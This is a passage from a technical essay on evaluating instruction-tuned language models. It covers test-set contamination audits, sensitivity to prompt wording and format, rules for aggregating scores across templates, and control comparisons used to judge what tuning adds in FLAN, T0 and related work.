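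Those percentages are relative. The absolute drops were 0.4 and 0.1 points, both smaller than the standard error of the clean score (about 1.4 points for PIQA and 0.4 for ReCoRD). The audit's scores are also strangely low. FLAN averaged 80.9% on PIQA in the main results and 23.7% in the audit, where chance is 50%. On ReCoRD, it scored 67.8% in the main results and 4.6% in the audit. Wei and colleagues say the scores "differ slightly" because the audit used a single template per dataset, but a change of template is unlikely to lower the PIQA score by 57 points, to far below chance. The audit probably scored these datasets in some other way, in which case the small drops are weak evidence about the results with the asterisks.

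### What fourteen examples can establish

On the first round of ANLI, FLAN scored 57.1% on the clean examples and 48.1% on the full set. If memorised examples had inflated the full score, the clean score should have been lower. This is only weak evidence against inflation, because there were just 14 clean examples. FLAN got eight of them right, and with two fewer it would have scored 42.9%, below its score on the full set.

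The 95% confidence interval for eight out of 14 runs from about 29%, which is below chance, to about 82%, which is far above the score of a model trained directly on NLI data. The result is therefore compatible with either no contamination effect or a very large one. On the second round of ANLI, which had 21 clean examples, the score moved 4.8 points in the opposite direction, as one would expect from noise.

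Estimating the clean score to within three points either way would take about 1,070 clean examples, but the whole test set for this round has 1,000. The audit is most precise for datasets such as BoolQ, with 2,515 clean examples, where it found almost no difference. It has very little statistical power for the dirtiest datasets, where checking for leakage matters most. Wei and colleagues noted that results varied more when there were fewer clean examples.

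Even a large clean subset may differ from the rest of the test in ways unrelated to memorisation. For instance, examples with passages from obscure sources are more likely to be clean, and they may also be harder. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that nothing guarantees the two groups are alike.

The labels also differ from one model to the next, so a list of clean examples made for one model doesn't show which examples were in another's training data. *GLaM* (2021), which describes another Google language model, reports an audit by the same method on a different pretraining corpus. It lists 7.86% of BoolQ's examples as clean, compared with 76.9% in FLAN's audit. For RTE, the figures are 45.1% and 66.1%.

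### Checking the tuning mixture

FLAN's audit covered only pretraining text, while Iyer and colleagues looked for leaks between the tuning tasks and the test tasks. For each pair of tuning and test tasks, they filled in the templates and measured the share of test examples that had a 13-gram in common with the tuning examples. If the share was above 1%, someone read through the pair to decide whether tuning on one task would give an unfair advantage on the other. If it would, the team removed one of the two tasks.

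About 14,000 pairs crossed the 1% threshold and needed a human decision. That is about one in 13 of the roughly 188,000 possible pairs between the final split's 1,545 tuning tasks and its 122 development and test tasks. Some of the overlap may have come from the instructions, since the matching ran on completed prompts and a long instruction can easily contain 13 words that appear in another.

The team kept pairs that shared only a broad source, such as Wikipedia, and had unrelated answers. Wei and colleagues applied the same reasoning to ANLI, and removing every such pair would have been impractical because so many datasets draw on Wikipedia. Keeping such pairs is safest when the test prompt includes the passage, since every model can then read it. If the test asks for facts from memory, a tuning task built on the same articles could teach the model some of the answers, even though the task's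 own answers look unrelated.

The human review is the most valuable part of this procedure, because a reader can notice when two tasks are the same question in different forms. But the reader only sees pairs that share wording. BoolQ and an NLI dataset built on different passages might never reach the threshold for review, however similar the tasks are.

### Why rewordings get through

Changing one word in every 13 defeats a 13-gram search, no matter how long the text is. In the two versions of the duck problem, the longest shared run is four words. Yang and colleagues report that even a 10-gram search misses the pair.

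N-gram matching also produces false positives. Yang and colleagues show two unrelated group theory questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each question presents two statements and offers the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), and these shared options were enough to produce a match.

To see how much a missed rewording could matter, Yang and colleagues rewrote whole test sets and trained models on the rewritten versions. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. The same model scored 80.9% on the original English MMLU after training on a Chinese translation of its questions and options.

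This was a deliberate worst case. The models trained on a reworded copy of every test item, and in the MMLU experiment they made 16 passes through the data. Ordinary training would not include this much exposure to the test items. The results show that a model can score very highly after training on contaminated data that passes the standard check, but not how often such contamination happens by accident.

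Yang and colleagues also searched real datasets. They picked out the training items closest in meaning to each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether any was a rewording. In samples of two popular pretraining collections, they found overlap with 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They also found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a tuning dataset written by GPT-3.5. A language model that writes training data can unintentionally reproduce test problems it saw in its own training.

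*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions and discussions of problems to the list of things that can point to an answer after a developer has deleted the exact questions. Even a search for paraphrases would miss much of this material, since a forum thread about a puzzle need not restate the puzzle.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a larger version of the two-stage search on all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training items where learning to solve the item is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, the test problem asks for a function to flatten a nested list (a list that contains other lists), and the training data contained a function that does this with a different method and different variable names.

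They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

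Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their automatic judge missed some true duplicates. However, the CodeForces figure could be too high. The judge compared each problem with 100 candidates from each of five datasets, and one false positive is enough to count the problem as duplicated. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A stronger model reviewed the flagged pairs to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches were real duplicates.

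The definition is also broad enough to be disputed. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a programmer who had practised it would not usually be accused of having seen the exam in advance. Such practice may be legitimate for a test of general programming knowledge, but it defeats the purpose of a held-out test.

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues divided several benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries for the model to solve, Olmo 3 scored 66.0% before this training. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score to as much as 87.5% on the duplicated half and 87.9% on the other. Training on texts that were only similar changed the score little. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score by 8.7 points on the duplicated half and 7.2 on the other. On ZebraLogic, semantic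 duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered the score by more than eight points.

The n-gram audits compare scores on clean and dirty examples, which can reveal contamination only if it helps the dirty ones more. When Olmo 3 trained on exact copies of half of MuSR, it scored 87.9% on the copied half and 87.3% on the rest. An auditor might have concluded from the 0.6-point difference that the contamination was harmless, even though it had raised the whole score by more than 20 points. FLAN's nearly identical scores on clean and dirty examples can't rule out a similar effect.

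Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, or four in every 10,000 training items. To match that rate, they built tuning sets of 10,000 examples with four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and trained three base models on them. Scores on the other 125 mysteries were higher than after training on clean sets of the same size, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

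"Realistic" needs some qualification. The rate comes from simple Python exercises, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. With 125 mysteries duplicated at once, the duplicates made up 5% of the tuning set, which the models went through ten times. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. Still, the effect appeared in all three models and is as large as many of the gains researchers have credited to instruction tuning.

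### Removing the overlap and retraining

A more direct check is to remove the suspicious material from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the result changes. This compares both models on the same test examples, so it avoids comparing clean examples with dirty ones.

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, provide a recent example. They wanted tuning data that teaches a model to follow instructions without also passing on another model's factual knowledge. To write each response, they used a tuned model together with its own base model, and at every step picked the token v with the highest value of

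log P(v | tuned model) − log P(v | base model),

considering only tokens that the tuned model found reasonably likely. Models trained on these responses did better than models trained on other public datasets. But the 250,333 instructions came from logs of real conversations with chatbots, and the tests might have contained some of the same requests.

The logs contained exact matches for 32.5% of the 80 prompts in MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The figure was 23.7% for the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.2% for WildBench, which uses 1,024 real conversations. Counting close matches as well raised the figure to 51.3% for MT-Bench and 39.0% for AlpacaEval 2.0.

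Ichinose and colleagues then removed every instruction that closely matched a test prompt and trained Llama 3.1 8B again on 80,000 examples from each filtered dataset. The table compares the results with those from the full datasets. A language model acts as the judge in both tests, and the AlpacaEval figure is the percentage of answers it preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's:

| Tuning data | WildBench, full | WildBench, filtered | AlpacaEval, full | AlpacaEval, filtered |
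|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, responses from Gemma 3 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| Responses from Gemma 2, same source of instructions | 36.2 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.1 |
| WebR-Pro, rewritten web text | 37.2 | 39.4 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| WildChat, other chatbot logs | 21.7 | 19.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the new data still led the best of the other datasets by 33.7 points after filtering, down from 38.4. Even before filtering, overlap was a poor explanation for the lead over the Gemma 2 dataset, which drew its instructions from the same logs and so had a similar chance of containing test prompts.

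The new method's scores fell by two to three points. Removing the overlap may have caused this, but the training set had also shrunk to less than a third of its original size. Scores for WildChat, which came from different logs and shrank even more, fell by one to two points. Training a second control model on 80,000 examples chosen at random from the unfiltered data would have separated the two causes.

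The filter compared strings of characters, so reworded copies could remain. Ichinose and colleagues had also measured similarity of meaning but did not use it to decide what to remove. They left MT-Bench, the test with the most overlap, out of the retraining experiment.

The same check would suit a held-out cluster. For FLAN, it would mean removing the tuning examples that resemble NLI items, replacing them with an equal number of unrelated ones, and tuning again. Removing BoolQ in the same way would test for a disguised task, which no text search can do. Removing leaks from the pretraining data would mean pretraining the base model again on trillions of tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues avoided this retraining by adding known duplicates to a clean tuning set and measuring how far the score rose.

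## Choosing the prompts

After grouping the tasks and checking for leaks, researchers still have to choose the wording of the prompt, which can change the score by 20 points or more. A held-out score therefore reflects both the task and the prompt. Wei and colleagues, for example, report FLAN's score on SNLI as 43.0%, averaged over nine templates with a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

### One question in four formats

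The collections that Iyer and colleagues merged for OPT-IML came with prompts in different styles. To illustrate this, they print four versions of one item from COPA, a dataset in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The event is "The terrorist set off the bomb." Option 1 is "The bomb exploded." and option 2 is "The bomb was deactivated."

| Collection | Prompt | Correct answer |
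|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition of the task, a description of the input layout and an order to reply "1" or "2", followed by: [event] (1) [option 1] (2) [option 2] | 1 |
| PromptSource, the source of T0's prompts | Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative. [event] so... - [option 1] - [option 2] | The bomb exploded. |
| FLAN | [event] What is the effect? OPTIONS: - [option 1] - [option 2] | The bomb exploded. |
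| CrossFit | [event] (A) [option 1] (B) [option 2] | The bomb exploded. |

The prompts differ in content as well as style. Only the FLAN and PromptSource versions make clear that the model should look for an effect. The CrossFit version has no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the layout.

A familiar format can help even when the task is new, because holding out a cluster removes its tasks from the tuning mixture but not the prompt format. A model trained on FLAN's other clusters, but never on COPA or anything like it, would still have seen thousands of prompts that end with the word OPTIONS and a list, each followed by an exact copy of one line from the list. Given a COPA item in that format, the model will have learned the form of the answer already and only has to choose between the two events. In the Super-NaturalInstructions version, it would also have to infer from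 the prompt that "1" stands for an explosion.

Iyer and colleagues worried that one format would dominate their mixture, since 71% of its examples would have come from Super-NaturalInstructions and only 5% from FLAN. They tuned the 30-billion-parameter model on ten mixtures with different proportions. On fully held-out FLAN tasks, the zero-shot score was 79.2 with the original proportions and 91.2 with a mixture of 25% FLAN, 35% PromptSource and 25% Super-NaturalInstructions.

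The experiment does not show how much of the 12-point gap is due to FLAN's format, because several shares of the mixture changed at once. Six of the mixtures contained even more FLAN data (35%), and they scored between 81.2 and 88.0. The scores are also noisy. They are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests that they come from a single task with 250 test prompts. If so, each has a standard error of about two points, and a 12-point gap is probably too large to be chance.

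### When the instruction lowers the score

HellaSwag is the clearest case of a prompt changing a result. In this dataset, the model reads the start of a description and picks the most plausible of four endings. One item begins with a man writing in the snow on a car, and in one of the endings he adds wax to the windshield. A typical T0 prompt contains the question "How does this sentence end?", the start of the description and the four endings, marked (a) to (d).

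With prompts like this, T0's median accuracy was 33.65%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are "largely redundant" when the task is to finish a piece of text. Webson and colleagues followed this up by testing T0 on the same dataset without the instruction, and accuracy rose to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's.

Without an instruction, the task resembles pretraining, since the model only has to estimate how likely each ending is to follow the text. The instructed prompt requires it to compare a list of options and reproduce the right one. The new prompt may have dropped the list as well as the instruction, so the list could explain some of the difference.

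T0's score of 33.65% is better evidence of how well it follows instructions on this task than its score of 57.93%, which came from prompts without an instruction and so can't measure instruction following. The higher score is better evidence of what T0 can predict about everyday events.

On Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, T0 scored higher without the instruction (62.15%) than with it (a median of 60.46%).

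Easily overlooked details can matter as much as the instruction. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. T0 scored 18.7% on the official version and 27.8% when Webson and colleagues used the fill-in-the-blank prompt written by GPT-3's developers. It scored 40.5% when they also used those developers' copy of the text, which had not been converted to lower case or split into tokens. Webson and colleagues left LAMBADA out of their main results, partly because of these discrepancies.

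### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

T0 scored 32.3 ROUGE-L on the held-out tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, barely more than the 30.2 of its base model. A model that Wang and colleagues tuned from the same base scored 62.0. They suspect T0 did poorly because of the style of the prompts. T0 had trained on short, varied requests, whereas their prompts contain a definition averaging 57 words and two worked examples.

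This is plausible, but their model had also trained on different tasks from T0, which could account for much of the gap. A second experiment by Wang and colleagues is more informative because it varied only what the prompts contained. They tuned 3-billion-parameter models on the same tasks, with different parts of the instructions, and then tested each model on prompts of every kind. These are some of the ROUGE-L scores:

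| Training prompts | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

When given only a definition, the model trained on examples scored 22.6 points below the model trained on definitions, so an unfamiliar kind of prompt can halve a score. A change of wording alone may have a smaller effect, because a definition and a set of examples carry different information. The table also shows that the model trained only on definitions did slightly better when the prompt included examples, so including examples probably did not lower T0's score.

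Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested wording more directly. They had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench, and compared these with instructions from each model's tuning data that suited the same type of task.

All five models scored lower on average with the new instructions. The drop ranged from 2.2 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a successor to FLAN, to 5.6 for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. (The paper's introduction gives the Flan-T5 drop as 6.9 points, which does not match its table of results.) Scores fell much more on some tasks than on others. T0++ lost 11.4 points on yes/no tasks from BIG-bench but gained 0.7 on multiple-choice questions. Alpaca's accuracy on tasks with several categories fell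 by almost half, from 32.1% to 16.4%.

No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the students' multiple-choice instructions being similar to those in the tuning data. They measured the distance between the two sets in Flan-T5's internal representations and found it was smaller for MMLU than for BIG-bench.

Their oddest result was that, on seven BIG-bench datasets, the largest Flan-T5 model did better with a familiar instruction for a completely different task than with a correct but unfamiliar one, as long as both called for the same form of answer. This is hard to explain if the model was following the instructions. The result covers only one model and a small set of tasks, but it shows how a good held-out score can come from recognising a format.

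Wei and colleagues wrote the FLAN templates for both the tuning tasks and the test tasks, so the model was already familiar with the style of the new NLI prompts. A stricter test would include prompts written by people who had never seen the tuning templates.

Worked examples in the prompt make its wording less important, probably because they show the model what an answer should look like. On SNLI, the standard deviation among FLAN's templates fell from 7.4 points to 2.4 when the prompt included examples, and on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, it fell from 6.5 to 0.9. On WNLI, however, it rose from 10.6 to 11.0.

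### Turning several scores into one

A score from a single prompt can be badly unrepresentative. GPT-3's developers reported 63.5% on RTE from one prompt. Webson and colleagues ran what was probably the same model, through OpenAI's paid service, on the ten RTE prompts they had used to test T0. It scored 58.8% on the prompt identical to the published one and a median of 52.96% on the other nine, close to the 50% expected from guessing. T0's median was 81.23%.

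The nine GPT-3 scores were also close together, with an interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of only 1.28 points. This doesn't show that the model is robust to wording, because a model that guesses will score about 50% however the question is worded. A measure of spread is only useful alongside the score and the guessing baseline.

Once there are several scores, researchers have to decide how to report them. FLAN and T0 between them used three rules:

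| Rule | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over templates (FLAN) | The expected score with a typical instruction | A few failed templates can pull it down a long way |
| Median and interquartile range (T0) | The score of a middling prompt, and how much the middle half varies | It can hide complete failures on the worst prompts |
| Best template on labelled development data (FLAN) | The score for someone who can try out prompts on examples with known answers | It uses labelled examples from the held-out task |

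Choosing the mean or the median can even change which model ranks higher. Webson and colleagues give both for CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which the model identifies stereotypes. T0 had a mean of 59.2% and a median of 83.8%, while T0++ had a mean of 62.7% and a median of 64.4%. T0 is therefore 19.4 points ahead on the median but 3.5 behind on the mean. T0's figures imply that the worse half of its prompts averaged less than 35%, which the median alone would not show.

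To apply the third rule, researchers run every template on a development set, keep the one with the highest accuracy and report its score on the test set. Because the development and test items are different, this score is a fair estimate of how well the chosen template works. But it is not strictly zero-shot, because researchers used labelled examples from the held-out task to choose the template, even though the model never trained on them. Webson and colleagues rejected the practice for this reason.

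Choosing one of ten templates uses only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information from the labels at most, but it can change the score a lot. On WNLI, FLAN averaged 61.0% across its templates and scored 74.6% with the template that did best on the development set.

FLAN's 20 wins out of 25 against GPT-3 depend on choosing its prompts with a development set. Wei and colleagues justify this by noting that such a set is sometimes available for prompt engineering. Webson and colleagues believe that GPT-3's developers tuned the prompts behind its published scores by hand, so the comparison may be fairer than it looks. But it still compares models with selected prompts, so someone who types a single instruction, with no labelled examples to test it on, should expect something closer to FLAN's mean score across prompts.

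### Whether more training templates help

If models depend on familiar wording, training them on more wordings should help. The FLAN and T0 papers both tested this and reached different conclusions.

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset to stop FLAN from overfitting to any one template. They tuned models with one, four or ten templates per dataset and tested them on three held-out clusters, including NLI. Extra templates made almost no difference when each training cluster contained one dataset, and none when it contained four. Adding datasets improved performance by almost 10% on average. The small effect of templates surprised Wei and colleagues, who suggested that models of this size may not easily overfit to a single task.

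Webson and colleagues found that extra prompts did help T0. They report a median for each of 11 held-out datasets, and averaging these gives the following:

| Training prompts per dataset | Average of the 11 medians |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 43.2% |
| 1 | 57.3% |
| 5.7 on average | 60.0% |
| 8.0 on average, including prompts that change the task | 62.5% |

Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 also narrowed the interquartile range on seven of the 11 datasets. But the first prompt accounts for most of the improvement, and about half of each later gain comes from CB, which has only 56 test items. Without CB, those gains are 1.6 and 1.4 points.

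Webson and colleagues think their prompts helped more because they were more varied. They collected the prompts from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to be creative. One prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written in the voice of a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two posts. Ten similar templates may teach a model little more than one does. But FLAN and T0 also differed in size, architecture and pretraining method. To settle whether variety was the cause, researchers would have to train the same model on a fixed number of templates per dataset and vary only how much the templates differ from one another.

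Both results are compatible with a small benefit from extra templates. Neither suggests that they make a model indifferent to wording.

### How sensitive models are to prompts

Even changes that leave every word of the instruction alone can affect accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only features such as capital letters, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options. A prompt might contain "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage", or a different separator after it. For a set of equivalent formats p₁ to pₙ, they define the spread as

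spread = max accuracy(pᵢ) − min accuracy(pᵢ).

Sclar et al. (2023) tested ten prompt formats for each of 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some of the typical spread could be chance. With 1,000 test items, ten equally good formats would differ by four or five points from best to worst if their errors were unrelated, and by less if they failed on the same items. But chance can't explain spreads of 70 points, and neither larger models nor instruction tuning eliminated the sensitivity to format. Across 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

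The prompt format can also change which model scores higher. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, led by at least two points with one format, switching to another format put the other ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues conclude that a format that suits one model may not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison.

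*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews similar findings, mostly on older models. In one study, the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. In another, of 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instruction changed the models' ranking.

More recent models are still sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, lost about as much accuracy as openly available models when researchers altered individual words in the prompt or added extra context, though it was less affected by padding. Commercial models scored higher on average, so a more accurate model can still be sensitive to these changes.

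*AlienBench* (November 2026), a test of how structurally novel a model's writing is, compared the model rankings produced by its original prompt and five alternative wordings. The rank correlation between two wordings, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Mistral Large 4's average score was 5.16 with one wording and 7.97 with another. Each model wrote only ten responses per wording, so random variation probably explains some of the differences in ranking. Scores for novelty may also be more sensitive to wording than scores for correct answers.

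Rewording a prompt can also help. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes tests of five chat models on 120 tasks, in which certain kinds of paraphrase, such as changes to word forms, raised many models' scores. A model that fails a task with one prompt may therefore still be able to do it.

### A protocol for held-out tests

These results suggest the following procedure for a held-out cluster:

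1. Write about ten prompts for each dataset before testing any model. Ask people who have not seen the tuning templates to write at least half of them.
2. Check that every prompt poses the same question. For COPA, that means stating whether the model should find a cause or an effect.
3. Find the most similar template in the tuning mixture for each prompt, and note whether the two call for the same form of answer. Report scores for familiar and unfamiliar formats separately.
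4. Vary the punctuation, spacing and capital letters across the prompts, so that no single format decides the result.
5. If the task amounts to finishing a text, add a version without an instruction, but keep its score out of the average.
6. Run every model on the same combinations of prompts and test items. If the budget is limited, use more prompts and fewer items per prompt.
7. Publish the score for each prompt, along with the mean, median, interquartile range, lowest score and guessing baseline. When comparing two models, also give the number of prompts on which each one wins.
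8. If labelled data helped to choose a prompt, report that result separately, state how many labelled examples and prompts were involved, and give every model the same opportunity. Do not call the result zero-shot.
9. If a language model grades the answers, test several wordings of the grading prompt too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists features that vary between such prompts, including whether the model is told "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge".

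The advice in step 6 follows from the two sources of error in an average score. If σ is the standard deviation among prompts, k the number of prompts, a the accuracy and N the total number of answers, each to a different test item, then

standard error ≈ √(σ²/k + a(1 − a)/N).

FLAN's figures for SNLI are σ = 0.074 and a = 0.43. With these values, using one prompt for 1,000 items gives a standard error of 7.6 points. Splitting the 1,000 items evenly among ten prompts reduces it to 2.8 points.

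## Choosing the comparisons that show what tuning added

A held-out score means little without another score to compare it with. FLAN's tuning left out sentiment analysis, yet with no worked examples it scored 92.6% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Its base model scored 51.0% without examples, about the same as guessing, but 92.3% when the prompt contained five. The five-example score suggests that the base model could already do the task, although the comparison without examples makes it look as if tuning taught the model something new.

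Each comparison can rule out a different explanation for a good score:

| Compare the tuned model with | Explanation this can rule out |
|---|---|
| The base model, without examples | The base model could already do the task from the prompt alone |
| The base model, with worked examples | Tuning only brought out an ability that a few examples would also bring out |
| A model tuned on the same data without instructions | Any training on many tasks would have helped as much |
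| A model given empty, irrelevant or misleading instructions | The meaning of the instruction makes no difference |
| A trivial rule, such as guessing among the permitted labels or copying the input | Knowing the form of the answer is enough |
| A model trained on the test task | A low score only means that the task is too hard or too badly labelled |

### The base model, with and without examples

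Wei and colleagues published most of the scores needed for the first two comparisons and the last. French-to-English translation is in BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with reference translations, and the other rows are percentages of correct answers:

| Dataset | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
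| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 45.6 |
| SNLI | 33.3 | 54.7 | 43.0 | 91.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 57.4 |

On the first three tasks, tuning and worked examples had almost the same effect. The simplest explanation is that the base model already had the ability and needed some indication of what to do. On SNLI, examples helped more than tuning did. ANLI is the only task where FLAN clearly beat the base model with examples, so it is the best evidence in the table that tuning added something examples could not.

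The base model's scores may be too low, however. Wei and colleagues tested it with prompts written for GPT-3, because the base model scored near zero on most text-generation tasks when given FLAN's instructions. It is fair to give each model a suitable kind of prompt, but nobody had adjusted GPT-3's prompts for the base model. Wei and colleagues also included as many examples as would fit, up to ten, instead of finding the number that worked best.

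The last column is not a true upper limit either. The SNLI and ANLI scores come from BERT-large, a far smaller model than FLAN, and on TriviaQA the trained model did worse than FLAN. Researchers would have to train FLAN's own base model on the test task to find out how much room for improvement remains.

Tuning can also make a model worse at held-out tasks. When Wei and colleagues repeated the test at five model sizes, tuning raised average held-out scores for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity.

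### Tuning without instructions

FLAN's gains could have come from training on many tasks and not from the instructions. To check this, Wei and colleagues tuned two more versions. One received only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. The other also received the names of the task and dataset, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs."

The table gives their results on four held-out clusters. The last row averages the base model's main results over the same datasets and was not part of their experiment.

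| Tuned on | Tested with | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset names | Names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
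| Nothing (base model) | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

Tuning on bare inputs and outputs left the average roughly where it started, so training on many tasks can't explain FLAN's gain by itself. Adding names closed about half of the gap to FLAN. (On NLI, the model tuned and tested with names even beat FLAN, mainly because of one dataset with 56 items.)

Wei and colleagues conclude that training with instructions is crucial. That is true of their setup, but the experiment doesn't show that FLAN used the meaning of the instructions. The version tuned on inputs alone was given instructions only during the test, so it may have failed because the prompts were unfamiliar. They had little choice but to test it with instructions, because an input alone would not have specified the task. The version tuned and tested with task names avoids this mismatch, but names such as "Translation"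 also carry some meaning. A better control would tune the model on prompts that look like instructions but give wrong information about the task, or none.

### Removing the meaning from instructions

Kung and Peng ran controls of this kind on the Super-NaturalInstructions data, where a prompt contains a definition of the task and one or two worked examples. One original definition is an instruction to read a short story with two possible middles and pick the middle that makes the story incoherent, answering 1 or 2. Their simplified version is just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers, they removed the definition.

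LLaMA scored only about three points lower with the simplified definitions, on both free-text and classification tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model tuned on T0's data scored 60.7 with simplified prompts and 61.9 with the originals.

Part of the benefit of the full definitions may also be superficial. In one task, the model has to say what a number in a text refers to, and 94% of the correct answers contain the label "REFERENCE" plus some words from the text. The original definition repeats the word "reference" eight times. Models tuned on original definitions gave this label 55% of the time, compared with 4% for models tuned on simplified definitions. The label earned partial credit under ROUGE-L, although neither group got any of these answers exactly right.

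Kung and Peng also tried misleading examples, which had the right format but the wrong answer. Models tuned on these did almost as well as those tuned on correct examples when there were 50 or fewer training items per task, and slightly worse when there were 200. But misleading examples in the test prompt lowered the scores of every tuned model, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". The models therefore used the content of examples at test time, even if it had made little difference during tuning.

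These experiments are less decisive than they look, because each removed only one source of information about the task. Prompts with simplified definitions still contained correct examples, and prompts with misleading examples still contained the full definition, so a model could have inferred the task from whichever part remained.

The most informative control is the program that guesses among the valid labels, which had matched the model tuned on one example per task. Kung and Peng also forced two tuned models to choose from the permitted labels, so that neither could lose points for an invalid answer:

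| Model | Valid labels, unrestricted | Exact match, unrestricted | Exact match, restricted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 100% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% | 51.3% |
| T5 tuned on ten examples per task | 96.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% |

Without the restriction, T0 did worse than guessing, but with it T0 scored 8.7 points above the guesser and ahead of the tuned T5 model. Much of T0's problem was therefore the form of its answers, which hid some ability to do the tasks.

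### Irrelevant questions about NLI

Rank classification also removes the problem of invalid answers. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, used it to test models on RTE with more than 30 templates. Every T0 model had trained without NLI, which makes this a direct test of instructions on a held-out cluster. The templates fell into five categories:

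- Instructive templates pose the right question, for example "Are we justified in saying that", followed by the second sentence.
- Moderately misleading templates pose a related question, such as whether the second sentence is a paraphrase of the first.
- Extremely misleading templates pose an unrelated one, such as "is this a sports news?"
- Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the sentences, in one case about cooking bonito flakes.
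- Null templates contain only the two sentences.

A model that followed a misleading template, such as one that asks whether the two sentences are paraphrases, would do badly on RTE. In a sample of 30 RTE pairs, the second sentence followed from the first in 17, but only one pair was a paraphrase. Answering the paraphrase question correctly would therefore give the right RTE answer for about 14 of the 30 pairs, or 47%.

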